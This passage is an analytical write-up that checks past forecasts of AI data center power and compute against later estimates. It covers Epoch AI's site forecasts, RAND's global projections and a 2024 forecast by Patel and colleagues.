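When Epoch AI introduced its database, it expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its estimates now, converted with the same peak PUEs as before, show how those forecasts turned out:

| Site | Forecast | Current estimate | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
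| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | 859 MW since June | Not reached |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | April 2027 (projected) | 11 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months |

None of the five sites was on time, although the forecasts looked only two to eight months ahead. The forecast for Fairwater Atlanta overestimated the site's size, since all four buildings are running and the total is still below 1 GW. Epoch AI and Cleanview both give 859 MW, so their figures probably share a source and don't confirm each other. Part of the miss at Prometheus is also due to a correction, as Epoch AI later removed buildings that weren't part of the project. The rest comes mostly from the wait for power plants.

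The compute forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and the site had 1,475,000 by late November. Epoch AI expected Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin to have about 5 million H100e each when complete. Current projections are 4.1 million for Hyperion (18% less) and 4.5 million for Fairwater (10% less).

Fairwater Wisconsin's completion date has slipped eight months, from September 2027 to May 2028, but its first phase started in April 2026, only about a month late. Hyperion's first phase is still due in January 2028.

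All of these outcomes are Epoch AI's own estimates, so an error that it made in 2025 and hasn't noticed since wouldn't show up in the comparison.

### RAND and SemiAnalysis

In January 2025, RAND, a US policy research institute, published a projection of the power that AI data centers would need worldwide if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. Its summary, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), gives 10 GW of new capacity in 2025, a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The projected total for 2025, which ITU repeats, was about 21 GW.

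RAND's projection of 21 GW for 2025 was close. If chips start running a quarter after they are sold, AI facilities had an average of 17 GW over the year and about 25 GW at the end of it. But capacity grew by about 15 GW in 2025, 50% more than RAND projected. Epoch AI's year-end total of 30 GW includes chips that were not yet running.

RAND's projection of 68 GW for 2027 now looks slightly low. Chips sold by September 2026 need about 50 GW, and if sales add another 20 GW every nine months, the total will pass 68 GW by the middle of 2027. After that, capacity would have to double only about every 19 months to reach 327 GW at the end of 2030, which is slower than it doubles today. But at $30 billion per gigawatt, going from 50 GW to 327 GW would cost about $8 trillion, or roughly $2 trillion a year. The four largest hyperscalers plan to invest just over a third of that annual amount in 2026.

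RAND also projected that a single location could need up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in March 2026, about two years early. The 8 GW projected for 2030 is between the 13-month and 20-month projections in the table above.

In March 2024, Patel and colleagues forecast that the IT power of the world's data centers would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW by 2026, with AI using about 40 GW of that. The estimate from chip sales is roughly 38 GW for AI in late 2026, about 5% lower. Patel and colleagues also expected AI to pass 10 GW by early 2025. The AI chips in operation had about 7 GW of IT power at the start of that year and probably passed 10 GW in the spring, a few months later than forecast.

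Their method explains some of this accuracy. They forecast shipments of each type of AI chip and added the power its servers and networks would need, so they relied on manufacturers' production plans instead of a past growth rate. They also checked the result against more than 3,500 data centers in North America. Part of the agreement may be luck, since the 38 GW estimate could itself be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

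Other forecasts from that time were much less accurate. The IEA's 2024 electricity report suggested that AI data centers would use 90 TWh in 2026, which Patel and colleagues called an underestimate. The IEA now puts their use in 2025 at 155 TWh, and even the stricter estimate from chip sales is about 105 TWh. Some authors were still repeating an older worst case of 7,933 TWh for all data centers by 2030, which would require a 16-fold increase from the 485 TWh used in 2025.

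Judging by past projections, chip supply is the better basis for estimating world totals two or three years ahead, and project lists, with an allowance for delay, are better for the largest sites. If the sites due in early 2028 slip by four months, as Colossus 2 and Abilene did, the largest site in May 2028 would be Hyperion at 1.6 GW instead of Fairwater at 2.3 GW. Unannounced expansions would raise that figure, as they did at Colossus 2. About 2.3 GW is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the largest site in May 2028, and 3.6 GW is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.
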